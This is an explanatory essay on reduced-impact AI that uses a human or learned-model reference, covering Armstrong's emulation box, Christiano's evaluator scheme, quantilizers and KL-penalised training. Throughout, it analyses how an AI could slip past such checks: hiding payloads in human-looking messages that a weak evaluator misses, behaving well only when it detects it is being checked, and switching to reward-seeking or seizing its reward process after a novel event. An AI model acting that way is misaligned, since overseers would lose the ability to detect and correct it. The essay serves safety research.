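A human volunteer would be available now, but would have to die, forget or stay silent after each run, because they would know who wrote the message. Nobody knows in advance whether the starting signal will get through, so a volunteer has to be in the box every time. If the signal fails once in a million attempts, a million runs would require a million deaths or lost memories for about one message written by a volunteer. Recruiting people who are already dying would give the designers a reason to want them to die on schedule.

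A vow of silence is kinder, but the penalty then depends on the volunteer keeping the vow. A volunteer who talked would expose the AI, so the AI would have a reason to prevent this.

### Three substitutes

For short messages, Armstrong suggests a chatbot with access to a huge collection of human responses. To get financial advice, designers could impose a specialised vocabulary on the chatbot or train it on financial news. The AI would then imitate the "luckiest chatbot" instead of the best human adviser.

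Armstrong expected a chatbot to make the odds easier to calculate. The emulation's 0.1% chance of success was only assumed, but designers can run a chatbot a million times, count how often it recommends each share, and check what the same advice would have earned in the past. Counting works well for common messages but not for rare ones. If a million runs produced no dangerous message, the true rate could still be about three in a million, far above the one in a trillion assumed earlier for an emulation that hides a payload.

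The chatbot also lacks the emulated person's judgement. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model a simulation if it reproduces a system's outputs, and an emulation only if it also reproduces the internal causes. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary, which could copy the writer's style and opinions but, if asked about a childhood memory that the diary didn't mention, would probably make one up. A chatbot in the box is a simulation in this sense. The penalty works just as well with a chatbot, because the AI only has to match whatever is in the box. But Armstrong's reasons for trusting the emulation don't apply to a chatbot, because it isn't a copy of a sensible person.

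For some questions, a simple program can replace the writer. Suppose the users want to know which of 1,000 stocks will rise most over the coming year. If the AI stays off, the program picks one at random. Its chance of naming the winner is exactly 1 in 1,000, so nobody has to estimate what a human would have written.

Conditioning on success works unusually well here. A random pick that turns out to be right names the winning stock, just as an AI that always picks the winner does. Both therefore leave behind the same kind of world, and the AI's expected likelihood ratio is 1, the lowest possible. The AI can also hide little in its answer, since a choice among 1,000 names conveys only about ten bits.

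The odds are exact only if the answer doesn't affect the outcome. Suppose ten of the stocks trade so rarely that the users' own purchases would push any of them to the top. A random pick would then succeed about 11 times in 1,000, ten times by landing on one of these stocks and once by luck among the rest. These stocks would account for ten in every eleven successes, so the AI could name one of them that often without standing out. The users would mostly be paying for a price rise they had caused.

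Armstrong and O'Rourke discuss the same problem in a later design, the low-bandwidth Oracle, which can only choose from a list of answers that its designers consider safe. They prefer to ask it questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not the Oracle gives one. The worst questions let the Oracle make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

A fixed list rules out any answer that its designers didn't think of, including "don't buy any of these". The list also has to be short. If only one answer is right, Armstrong's floor of 1 in 10,000 limits the list to about 10,000 entries, or 13 bits. Splitting a longer answer between several Oracles brings back the risk of collusion. Armstrong and O'Rourke would allow splitting only if people can check and reward the first part before asking for the second, which isn't always possible.

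Lists can still help with questions that have no obvious right answer. For deciding which research project to fund, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding both the Oracle's choice and a random project from the list, then rewarding the Oracle according to how much better its choice turned out than the random one. People could judge "better" however they liked.

Armstrong's last substitute allows a much wider range of answers. Online users submit answers, and the AI selects the best one. If the AI is off, a program selects one at random. Every answer exists before the AI starts, so the AI can't write a payload of its own. With 1,000 submissions, the program has exactly a 1 in 1,000 chance of selecting any particular answer, although nobody knows how many of them would work.

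However, strangers can write payloads too. Suppose one submission is a sound tip, another would make the users rich while doing serious harm, and the other 998 are useless. Under ¬X, the program is equally likely to select either of the two that work, so each accounts for half of the successes. The AI could then send the harmful one half the time without any penalty. With the emulation, it could send the payload only one time in a billion without penalty. Checking the submissions first would remove only the harm that people recognised.

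Ryan Carey, another researcher, thought the most obvious way to avoid inhuman behaviour was to have the AI choose among human suggestions. In a comment on Armstrong's post, he proposed that the AI could search freely for the best answer, then give the human suggestion closest to it. This would need a measure of closeness under which close answers have similar consequences, but changing a single digit can turn good advice into bad.

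### Christiano's five cases

A commenter on *The AI, the best human advisor* wanted to drop the emulation. The AI would learn from human writing and try to make its output look human, given that it had solved the problem. Christiano made a more detailed version of this argument in a comment on Armstrong's October post. He thought the natural approach was to train the AI until an evaluator couldn't tell its output from a human's. Armstrong instead wanted an observer to be unable to tell apart the two universes that resulted from the outputs. The only reason Christiano could see for this extra machinery was to stop the AI from having side effects.

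He was not optimistic about preventing side effects in this way, but thought that anyone who wanted to try could do it more directly. The operators would choose at random among five cases:

| Case | Chance | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 1% | Nobody runs the AI |
| Shredded | 1% | The AI runs, and the operators shred its output |
| AI judged | 1% | The AI and a human both write an answer; an evaluator sees the AI's, then the operators shred both |
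| Human judged | 1% | The same, except that the evaluator sees the human's answer |
| Used | 96% | People use the AI's output as intended |

One penalty depends on how well a hypothetical observer could tell "off" from "shredded", given that one of them had happened. Nobody uses an answer in either case, so any difference must come from something else the AI did, such as breaking out of its box. The other depends on how well the evaluator can tell "AI judged" from "human judged". If both penalties are large, the AI has to imitate the human while affecting the world only through its output.

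This removes the conflict between low impact and a useful answer. The coordinates for the moon laser could save the planet without adding to either penalty, because no one would fire the laser in the cases the penalties compare. The human also doesn't have to sit in a box or die, and the answers don't have to come from a list. Out of 1,000 questions, people would on average use the AI's answers to 960 and get no answer to 40. A human would have to answer 20 of those 40, and only the evaluator would see the results.

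The AI must not be able to identify which case it is in. Neither penalty covers what it does when people use its answer, so an AI that recognised that case could behave well 4% of the time and act without penalty the rest of the time. The operators could reduce this risk by choosing among the last four cases only after the AI had written its answer and shut down.

The side-effect penalty still relies on a hypothetical observer and has most of the problems of Armstrong's detectability test. But its baseline is less strange than a failed starting signal, because "off" is a planned outcome and the operators could agree beforehand to leave those questions unanswered.

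Christiano's scheme also doesn't favor answers that succeed. If the human's investment advice would make the users rich once in 1,000 attempts, a perfect imitation would do no better. Armstrong's solution is to compare only worlds where the advice worked. That is difficult to add to Christiano's scheme because the operators shred both answers and nobody follows the advice. The evaluator would have to judge from the text alone whether the advice would have worked, which might be possible for a mathematical proof but not for a stock tip.

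Armstrong and O'Rourke later used unread answers to reward accuracy instead of resemblance to a human. Their counterfactual Oracle can earn a reward only if a rare "erasure event" hides its answer from everyone. An automatic system then compares the answer with what happens and gives the Oracle a score, which could be minus the square of its error. If people read the answer, the Oracle has already shut down with a reward of zero, so it gains nothing by manipulating them.

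The two researchers tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. In their simulation, a published forecast partly fulfilled itself, so a company that would have made a profit of 6 made 7.8 if people read a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero for unread forecasts but not for published ones, because it had learned to predict what profits would be if nobody read the forecast. Such an Oracle can be more accurate than any human, but only on questions that the automatic system can settle without anyone reading the answer. To find out whether a medical treatment works, for example, people would have to test it even when they hadn't seen the Oracle's answer.

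### Meeting halfway

Imitation has another problem when the AI can't do everything the human can. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, Christiano describes a person who stacks blocks in three seconds and succeeds 95% of the time. The pile collapses the other 5% of the time. A robot can stack the blocks too, but it needs ten seconds, which would distinguish it from the person. It can knock the pile over just as a person would, though, so by many natural measures of similarity, it imitates the person best by knocking the pile over every time.

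Armstrong's penalty would give the same result. A robot that always failed would have an expected likelihood ratio of 1/0.05, or 20. A robot that succeeded slowly would have an infinite ratio, because the person never succeeds slowly.

*Mimicry and meeting halfway* avoids this by having the human, Hugh, work in a way that the AI, Arthur, can imitate. With the blocks, Hugh could take ten seconds. Arthur would then have a successful method to copy, and Eva, the evaluator, could no longer use speed to tell them apart.

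Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* applies this to a video game. Hugh sometimes collects a star, which the AI cannot learn to do, and Eva learns the rule "if it collects a star, it's a human". An AI trained to satisfy this rule might chase stars and score very few points, even if it could match Hugh's score in other ways. Hugh can fix this by examining Eva's rule and no longer collecting stars. Eva then has to learn a different rule, and the process repeats.

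Christiano describes the best this can achieve as the "intersection" of Hugh and Arthur. Suppose training stops improving and Arthur still can't do the task. Hugh always does it, so Eva can tell them apart if it can recognise success. Eva has in effect divided the ways of doing the task into those that look like Hugh's and those that look like Arthur's, and neither can find a successful method that looks like the other's. If there were a method that both could learn and Eva couldn't assign to either, Arthur could have learned it.

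Arthur can therefore learn only what Hugh can do reliably, which rules out Armstrong's investment advice. Christiano proposes giving Hugh AI assistants, so that Arthur imitates a person with much greater abilities. He suspected that this could take imitation far beyond human performance, but called it "a big open question".

Hugh doesn't have to demonstrate every task. Normally, Arthur chooses and carries out an action. Occasionally, either at random or because another system suspects an error, the process pauses before Arthur acts. Hugh then prepares his own action without seeing Arthur's, and Eva has to guess which action is whose. Eva gets 1 point for a correct guess and loses 1 for a wrong one, and Arthur's score is the negative of hers. As in the five cases, a small number of comparisons are supposed to control the AI's behaviour the rest of the time.

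### When the evaluator is weaker than the AI

Armstrong's idealised reasoner P is always more capable than the AI. But Christiano's evaluator has to exist and read real messages, so it might be much less capable than the AI that writes them.

This is not always a problem, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* uses Sudoku as an example. If humans always solve the puzzle, an evaluator can spot an imitator that fails by checking its grid. But the imitator's answers could differ from a human's in important ways that the evaluator can't detect, such as information hidden in an ordinary-looking picture.

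Suppose the AI hid a payload in every message and the evaluator noticed one payload in 1,000. The evaluator would guess the writer correctly 50.05% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss, so the penalty would be almost zero. Over 1,000 questions in Christiano's scheme, the evaluator would see about ten of the AI's messages and have a 1% chance of noticing any payload, while people would use 960 messages with a payload.

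Whether the AI would do this depends on its goals. Arthur tries only to fool Eva, and *Mimicry and meeting halfway* stresses that nobody rewards it for its effects on the world. Arthur would have no particular reason to add a payload, though a flaw in its training could give it one. An AI with a task of its own, like Armstrong's, has a reason to use any helpful trick that the evaluator would miss. A weak evaluator is therefore more dangerous if the designers also reward success at the task.

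Christiano wanted Eva and Arthur to have roughly equal abilities, citing experience with generative adversarial models, in which one AI produces imitations and another tries to detect them. Eva should also be able to recognise catastrophic consequences. Hugh would be very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, so an action that would lead to one is strong evidence that Arthur chose it. But a more capable Eva would also notice more harmless differences, and Hugh would have to understand them well enough to remove them from his own work.

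Taylor and colleagues list human imitation and the oversight of AI systems among their open problems. They consider a solution unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on the AI being unable to think of a particular strategy. An evaluator weaker than the AI can meet this standard for a Sudoku grid, because it can check everything there is to find. The evaluator fails the standard for a page of advice from a much more capable AI, because it is safe only as long as the AI doesn't discover what the evaluator overlooks.

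Arbital also describes a method called retrodiction, which has no evaluator to fool. The imitator gives a probability to each possible answer, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the human's actual answer. Developers train language models on human text with a score of this kind. Arbital says one advantage is that hidden messages are not a problem, since an imitator that put them in half of its answers would halve the probability of everything the human might write and lose one bit per question. But if it put them in one answer in 1,000, it would lose only about 0.0014 bits per question, which would be very hard to notice. The score also doesn't show how good the imitation is in absolute terms, so an imitator's inability to solve Sudoku might go undetected. And a human who is easy to imitate may not be easy to model in this way.

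## How much harm the human reference rules out, and what it costs

An emulation, a chatbot and a random choice from a list all limit the AI's harm through the same inequality. Let "harm" stand for any bad result of a message, such as a takeover of the world. In the ¬X-world, where the reference process writes the message, the chance of harm given the success announcement A is:

P(harm | A) = P(harm and A) / P(A) ≤ P(harm) / P(A)

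The inequality holds because harm and success together can't be more likely than harm alone. If the reference causes harm once in a billion messages and succeeds once in a thousand, at most one successful message in a million causes harm.

A user could also get a success by following the human's advice repeatedly until it worked. That would take a thousand messages on average, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of harm, so the total chance of harm would also be one in a million. An AI that matched the reference's successes would therefore be no more dangerous per success than repeatedly following the human's advice.

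Nobody has to define harm for this to work. The inequality applies to every kind of harm separately, including kinds that nobody has thought of, so the designers don't need the endless list of exceptions that Yudkowsky objected to. They only need good reason to believe that the reference rarely causes harm. The limit becomes useless as harm gets nearly as common as success:

| Reference's success rate | Harm once in a billion messages | Harm once in a million | Harm once in 10,000 |
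|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 | no limit |

These figures apply to the AI only as far as the penalty makes it match the reference. Even with the penalty weight μ at 100, an AI with a reason to do so could raise the probability of a harm from one in a million to about one in 10,000. The penalty does not cover harm that leaves no trace in the future slice.

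### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at MIRI, reached a matching bound in 2015 with a design called a quantilizer. It starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as everything a human might do, weighted by how likely the human is to do it. The quantilizer ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of them at random according to the original weights. It imitates the human when q is 1, and as q approaches zero, its choice approaches the best action the human had any chance of taking.

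Discarding the rest of the distribution makes each remaining action at most 1/q times as likely as before. For any cost that is never negative, it follows that:

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the trusted distribution

A quantilizer that draws from the top 10% therefore does at most ten times as much harm as the human on average, and one that draws from the top 1% does at most 100 times as much, as MIRI's announcement of the design, *New paper*, explains. If a harmful action counts as 1, any other action counts as 0, and q is 0.001, the chance of harm is again at most one in a million for a human reference that causes harm once in a billion actions.

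No other method achieves more expected utility than a quantilizer while keeping this bound for every possible cost. If a method chose some action more than 1/q times as often as the human would, and all the cost lay in that action, the method would break the bound. Each action's maximum probability is therefore 1/q times the human's. A quantilizer gets the most expected utility within these limits by giving the highest-ranked actions their maximum probability and working downwards until the probabilities add up to 1.

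Taylor's scheme gives the same result as Armstrong's if every message is certain to work or certain to fail and a quantilizer can tell which, because the top 0.1% of messages are then the successful ones. Otherwise the results can differ, because a quantilizer selects messages by its own estimate of their value, while Armstrong's penalty selects them by whether they actually succeed. Suppose a quantilizer's utility function scores investment tips by their advertised returns, and one human tip in 200 is a fraud whose advertised return is higher than that of any honest investment. A quantilizer with q at 0.001 would then recommend only frauds. Armstrong's condition would exclude them, because the users would not be rich a year later.

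Armstrong's AI still has to predict which messages will work, and could also be misled by a bad prediction. But more knowledge would correct that mistake, whereas the quantilizer would keep recommending frauds no matter how much it learned about them. Armstrong's condition is also pass or fail. A tip that makes ten billion dollars counts for no more than one that makes ten million, so the condition doesn't favour the most extreme of the successful plans.

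Taylor's scheme has a different advantage because its random draw enforces the limit on each action directly, while Armstrong's AI chooses its own message and has to be discouraged by a penalty. Even so, the LessWrong entry *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

### When quantilizing is worthwhile

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, divides an agent's true performance into an explicit reward, which the designers wrote down, and an implicit reward, which they left out. Carey assumes that the human demonstrations are adequate, meaning that their average implicit reward is no worse than −k. A teacher may forget to mention a mistake, in other words, but mustn't make it often. If the implicit reward is never positive, a quantilizer's expected performance is at least:

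(average explicit reward in the top fraction q) − k/q

This is the best guarantee for any strategy allowed to depart equally far from the demonstrations. Whether it beats plain imitation depends on how fast the explicit reward rises as q falls. Suppose success is worth $10 million and the emulation achieves it once in 1,000 attempts. Choosing only from the top 0.1% raises the expected reward from $10,000 to $10 million, but it can also multiply the hidden cost by up to 1,000. The guarantee therefore improves only if the hidden cost averages less than $10,000 per human message. If that cost comes entirely from a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe, the damage must be less than $10 trillion. Few people would value the loss of the world at so little, so even limiting the chance of catastrophe to one in a million may not justify using the AI to get rich.

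Carey's guarantee depends on the assumption that the implicit reward is never positive. Suppose one human message in 1,000 does a great deal of unmeasured good, and another does equally great harm. These cancel out on average, but a quantilizer might keep the harmful messages and discard the good ones. If the unmeasured good can be worth as much as c, the guarantee falls by a further c(1 − q)/q, or 999c when q is 0.001. If the implicit reward has no limit in either direction, only imitation has any guarantee. If it has a lower limit but no upper one, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or full optimisation, never from anything in between.

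Investment advice may well violate the assumption. A tip to back a small laboratory could lead to a new medicine or a new weapon, and neither would appear in the users' bank balance. MIRI's announcement lists this as one weakness of the quantilizer, which performs poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three games with deliberately faulty rewards. In the first, a car between two hills earned reward for being far to the right, so an ordinary learning agent stayed on the right-hand hill instead of driving to the finish. In the second, a simulated robot earned reward for leaning forward, and the agent leaned until it fell over. In the third, a pinball agent trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could score indefinitely. The quantilizers, which Carey trained on human players' better-scoring games, beat the reward-maximising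 agents in all three.

The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. One with q set to 0.01 clearly outperformed imitation in the leaning-robot game, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two. Pinball was the only game in which the theory offered a guarantee. As Carey notes, the agents had only a sample of human play and learned to copy it imperfectly, so the mathematical limit didn't strictly apply to them.

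### How safe the human is

Each of these bounds is a multiple of the human's own rate of harm, so it is only as reliable as the estimate of that rate. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) ask where trusted distributions come from and how to estimate their average error. For Armstrong's scheme, people would have to answer from what they know about a particular person in a very unusual position.

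A commenter on *The AI, the best human advisor* saw no reason to trust an emulation, since natural intelligence is no friendlier by design than a carelessly built AI. The commenter thought a human with the same power might be just as likely to destroy the universe, on purpose or by accident. The reply was that an emulation probably couldn't write a single message that would start a takeover of the universe, an argument that doesn't depend on human goodness.

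That answer is convincing for a takeover, which would require abilities that no person has shown. But people already know how to cause frauds and market panics, so the designers have to rely on the emulated person's character to prevent them.

The limit of three subjective weeks addresses a different worry, that an emulation with enough time might develop abilities no human has. The commenter who warned about computing time linked to *That Alien Message*, a story by Yudkowsky in which simulated people eventually outwit the beings running their simulation because they think much faster.

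More time to think might raise the chance of harm faster than the chance of success. Suppose three years of thinking raised the success rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and the rate of harm from one in a billion to one in a million. The limit on harm would then weaken from one in a million to one in 10,000.

Even three weeks in the box would differ from ordinary life, because the emulation may realise that it is a copy, that the AI failed to start, and that the designers will erase it within the hour. A sensible person might spend part of that time trying to survive. If one successful message in ten contained a plea not to be erased, the AI would do best to include such a plea one time in ten. If the emulation instead tried to frighten the users or trick them into saving it, the AI would have to copy that too. The designers therefore need to know how the person behaves under these conditions,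 which a good record as a financial adviser wouldn't show. Replacing the emulation with a learned model of the person would add the model's own errors.

### When harm helps the advice succeed

The chance of harm reaches the limit of one in a million only in the worst case, where every harmful message also makes the users rich. The earlier tip that makes money by crashing the market is an example, because the crash produces the profit. If harm and success are unrelated, knowing that the advice worked doesn't change the chance of harm, which stays at one in a billion.

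The choice of task therefore matters as much as the choice of human. Some kinds of harm can help an AI make money, such as taking other people's, but making a proof false or destructive doesn't bring it any closer to being valid. MIRI's announcement gives the example of an AI that is asked to reduce cancer and does so by increasing another fatal illness. A human would very rarely propose this, so a quantilizer would be unlikely to choose it. But because it achieves the stated goal, the quantilizer would choose it the full 1/q times as often as the human would.

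Greater selection can also make a system look better until it fails. Suppose the highest-scoring messages are all harmful and make up one in a million of the human's messages. A quantilizer that draws from the top 10% (q = 0.1) would send one of them once in 100,000 uses. The rate would be one in 1,000 with q at 0.001 and one in ten with q at 0.00001. With q at one in a million, every message would be harmful. The expected score would rise at each step. Demski and Garrabrant describe this danger when they compare the acceptable level of risk to a knob that seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly. Armstrong's minimum success rate of 1 in 10,000 limits how much selection the designers can apply, but it doesn't show whether they have already applied too much.

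### Many messages

A policy of sending many messages can be much riskier than sending one, even if every message meets the same limit on risk. If each message has at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, the chance that at least one of a thousand messages causes harm is at most one in a thousand. For a million messages, this upper bound reaches 100%, so the limit no longer rules out even certain harm. If each message independently had exactly a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, the chance that at least one of a million would do so is about 63%.

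Adding up the separate chances is reasonable only if each harm comes from a single message. Suppose three tips are harmless individually but together give one investor control over a country's grain supply. Selecting for success makes each tip up to 1,000 times as likely, so it can make the combination up to a billion times as likely. If a human giving three tips would produce the combination once in a billion attempts, the upper limit on the AI's chance of producing it is 1, which rules nothing out. This is why quantilizers do badly in repeated games, another weakness that MIRI acknowledges.

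The designers could treat the whole series as one choice and allow a total factor of 1,000, shared among the messages. With three messages, each could be about ten times as selective as the human, because 10 × 10 × 10 is 1,000. With ten messages, the factor for each would be about 2, so every message would be roughly the better of two human attempts. Protecting against harmful combinations therefore removes most of the AI's advantage within a few messages.

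Demski and Garrabrant raise the related concern that a quantilizer that builds other agents has no special reason to make them quantilizers. MIRI's announcement suggests that a quantilizer might avoid handing its decisions to a maximiser if doing so would be bizarre under the trusted distribution. Armstrong's AI shuts down after one message, which removes the most direct route to creating a successor, but it could still recommend that the users build or hire another AI. Human advisers might well recommend that too, and the reference can't exclude advice that humans would often give.

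### The probability of a text

Armstrong's minimum probability of 1 in 10,000 has to apply to success as a whole, because almost any exact text is far less likely than that. English carries roughly one bit per character, so a particular 300-character message has a probability of around 2⁻³⁰⁰, or one in 2 × 10⁹⁰. At the same rate, a typical text would fall below 1 in 10,000 after about 13 characters.

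The exact wording still matters to the penalty because it can become part of the evidence. Suppose the AI always sends the same 300-character tip. An observer who knows the AI's program can work out what it will send, so under X the text has a probability of 1. Under ¬X, even given success, the probability is only about 1,000 × 2⁻³⁰⁰. The likelihood ratio is then around 2 × 10⁸⁷, even though the tip may look ordinary. An observer who could only narrow the program down to a million equally likely candidates, each sending a different text, would still get a ratio of about 2 × 10⁸¹.

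To avoid this, the AI has to vary its wording as the human would. It also needs a source of randomness that the observer can't predict. Otherwise, the idealised reasoner P could run the program and find the text in advance.

An observer who knew nothing about the program would be much easier to fool, because they might think any human-sounding tip was about as likely to come from the AI as from the emulation. The AI could then always send the one human-sounding tip that best served its own purposes without looking suspicious.

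The limit on harm also requires the AI to vary its wording. If it always sent one text, that text could be about 2³⁰⁰ times as likely as it was under the human, and multiplying even a tiny risk by 2³⁰⁰ leaves no useful limit. Carey proves more generally that when the possible actions form a continuum, an agent that always picks the single action with the best weighted sum of reward and similarity to a human can suffer unlimited hidden losses. Armstrong's objective, u − μR, is a weighted sum of this kind, so it matters that R measures the whole distribution of messages and not how human each one looks.

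If the AI matches the human's successes, it has very little control over what it sends. Picking one attempt in 1,000 amounts to about ten bits of choice. A 300-character message holds about 300 bits, and the other 290 are as random as they would be in the human's own successful messages. Even so, text that looks entirely human can carry information that its readers miss.

### The limit on usefulness

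The same ten bits, or about 13 at Armstrong's minimum success rate, also limit how useful the AI can be. This much selection could be very valuable for a task at which people occasionally succeed, but it is useless for one that no human would complete in 10,000 three-week attempts, even if the AI could do it easily.

A proof from November 2026 shows how much the human reference excludes. The mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how often prime numbers occur. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, writes that this is probably more Lean code than humans have ever written.

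Three weeks contain about 1.8 million seconds, so an emulation would have to write more than nine lines a second without sleeping. A shorter proof might be possible, but the rival draft that Williams also reports runs to 900 pages, or 43 pages a day for three weeks. Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote it without AI assistance, and mathematicians were still checking it. Any realistic chance of success would be far below 1 in 10,000, so a reduced-impact AI that had found the proof would do best not to send it, and Armstrong's scheme would be unsuitable for the question.

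People could check this answer even though they had not been able to write it. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code within about a day, and several independent programs confirmed the proof. The human reference still excludes such an answer, because it limits messages by what a human could have written, not by what a human could verify. This is only partly a defect, since a valid proof of that length could still contain something besides mathematics.

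The same problem also shows why someone might accept such a severe limit. Williams recalls that Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), imagined an AI that was asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis and turned the solar system into computing hardware to do it. Under Armstrong's penalty, that would be a very large impact, because it would not happen if an emulation had written the proof.

The designers might try to get round the limit by asking for the proof in pieces. If a lucky emulation could write 10,000 lines in three weeks, they would need 1,700 messages. If each message had a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm by itself, the chance that at least one would do so would be at most 0.17%, but there would be no useful limit on harm from combinations of messages. Someone would also have to divide the proof into 1,700 pieces that a human could manage, and working out how might be as far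 beyond a lucky human as the proof itself.

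## When the human reference is a learned model

Developers already train AI systems with a penalty that resembles Armstrong's, though nobody has built his box. They start with a language model, a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. They train it on a huge collection of mostly human writing, so it learns to imitate the people who wrote the text. They then use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model to earn more reward, and often subtract from that reward a penalty for moving away from the original model. The original model serves as the reference in place of the emulation, much as a chatbot did in Armstrong's 2015 proposal.

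*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual objective:

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π (pi) is the policy, the model being trained, and π_ref is the fixed reference model. β (beta) sets the weight of the penalty, as μ does in Armstrong's u − μR. The reward normally comes from another model trained to predict which responses people prefer. That model makes mistakes, and the penalty is supposed to stop the policy from exploiting them.

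Developers estimate the KL divergence by sampling responses from the policy and averaging the log of the likelihood ratio between the policy and the reference. The penalty is therefore a kind of detectability test, but it applies only to the text.

Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a course on training language models, derives the policy that scores best on this objective. It gives each response a probability proportional to:

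π_ref(response) × exp(reward / β)

If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the policy approaches the distribution of the reference's successful responses as β gets smaller. Armstrong's AI should match the same distribution when the designers condition on success. If the reference succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, the KL divergence of this distribution from the reference is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. A nat is about 1.44 bits, so this is about ten bits, the same amount of choice that Armstrong's AI had in the investment example.

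Unlike Armstrong's penalty, this one doesn't depend on the state of the world at any later time. It ignores the effects of the text and anything the AI does besides writing tokens, so it does not restrict any back channel. But developers can calculate it from the two models' probabilities, whereas nobody can consult the idealised reasoner P.

A KL penalty also limits only an average. Suppose the reference would write a harmful response once in a billion times. A policy that wrote it half the time and otherwise imitated the reference would have a KL divergence from the reference of only about 9.7 nats. A quantilizer that could make any response at most e¹⁰ times as likely as it is under the reference would write the harmful one at most once in about 45,000 times.

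The most important difference is that the reference is a model of what people write rather than an actual human, so the model's errors become part of the standard.

### Close to the model but far from the human

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (RL is reinforcement learning), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a reward-seeking agent exploits those errors. They first point out that KL divergence, unlike distance on a map, can be infinite between the agent and the human even when both are close to the model.

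Their example uses three biased coins. The human is a coin that never lands heads. The model and the agent are identical coins that land heads with some small probability, say 1%. This gives:

- KL(human ‖ model) = ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats
- KL(agent ‖ model) = 0
- KL(agent ‖ human) = infinity

The last value is infinite because the agent sometimes does something the human never does. If heads earned a reward, the agent could also choose heads every time, which would give a value of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

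Ordinary training keeps only the first of these three numbers small, because an imitator scored on how well it predicts past human behavior loses very little by giving some probability to things people never do. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, notes that a response with zero probability under the reference stays impossible under a KL penalty. But language models usually give every token some probability, so a whole response may be extremely unlikely without being impossible.

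### What a careful imitator cannot rule out

Better imitation may not solve this, because the paper's main theorem is about an extremely good imitator, ξ (xi). ξ assigns a weight to every hypothesis about human behaviour that a computer program can express. A hypothesis whose program is n bits long starts with a weight of about 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler hypotheses start with more weight. Human actions then raise the weight of the hypotheses that predicted them. No computer could run ξ exactly, but Cohen and colleagues use it to represent unusually careful and open-minded reasoning.

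Suppose the AI reaches a situation that has never come up before. Their example is that its next action will probably send an email to the White House. Call this event E. Theorem 1 states that for any reward v below the highest achievable, there is a policy π that expects to earn more than v from then on. The proof also gives, in bits:

KL(π ‖ ξ) < d + K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ)

K is the length of the shortest program that computes something or, in the case of E, recognises it. U is the utility function that defines the agent's reward. The last term, vξ, is v multiplied by the probability that ξ assigned to the history so far. The policy needs this number to determine when its search for a good plan can stop, and one can often choose v to make the number simple. The constant d covers a few general pieces of code, such as a search procedure.

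For every hypothesis about the human, the proof constructs a twin that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts that the human will do whatever earns the most reward. The twin needs only a little extra code. The length of that code, Δ bits, is the right-hand side of the formula, so the twin starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original. Because the two have made identical predictions so far, past data cannot have changed this ratio.

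When E happens, at least 2^−Δ of the total weight therefore belongs to hypotheses that predict reward-seeking. If the agent seeks reward from then on, the switch adds at most Δ bits to its total penalty, however long it continues. If Δ were 100 bits, this would be about 69 nats, or 0.00007 nats per token over a million tokens. Developers who looked only at the average per token would hardly notice it.

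The human's character does not appear in the formula. Even if the people in the training data would never behave this way, ξ still assigns that behaviour some probability, because the data does not show them in the new situation. Simple behaviour is the hardest kind to exclude, and "do whatever earns the most reward" takes very little code.

The theorem shows that a dangerous policy can fit within a moderate KL limit, but not that training would find one. Cohen and colleagues add three assumptions to argue that high reward implies danger: the agent could get the most reward by taking control of the process that provides it, only unsafe strategies like this could secure near-maximal reward permanently, and the agent is clever enough to notice. Such an agent could imitate the reference, using none of its KL allowance, until something new happened, and then use all of it.

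Armstrong's AI has less opportunity to wait, because it sends one message and shuts down. But its situation is new from the start, since no training data show what people write when they wake up as an emulation in a box because an AI failed to start. A learned model would have to extrapolate, and Armstrong's limit on harm would depend on that extrapolation. If the model were 1,000 times as likely as the human to cause some harm, the limit on that harm would be 1,000 times weaker.

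### Why more data helps so slowly

More training data makes ξ a better imitator but does not change d or K(U). It helps mainly because more of the simple events have already occurred in the data, so the next new event takes a longer program to describe. Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest new event in a person's second month of life with the simplest new event from the past month. The recent one is probably harder to describe, though new things do still happen.

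They prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses events of the form "it is now time step T". Some very large numbers, such as 10^(10^10), have short descriptions, so there is always a future time step that is simple to describe. Even log₂ log₂ t, which rises only from 4.3 to 5.3 as t goes from a million to a trillion, eventually outgrows this complexity.

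This is a worst case, and an agent with a short life might not reach the next simple date. But the paper notes a similar problem in practice with self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions after training on enormous datasets.

Replacing KL divergence with total variation distance could make matters worse. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event. Under a limit of 0.1, an agent could take the action with the highest reward 10% of the time, even if the human would never take it. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, only reward-maximising actions become more likely. This holds even when the reference is a perfect copy of a trustworthy person.

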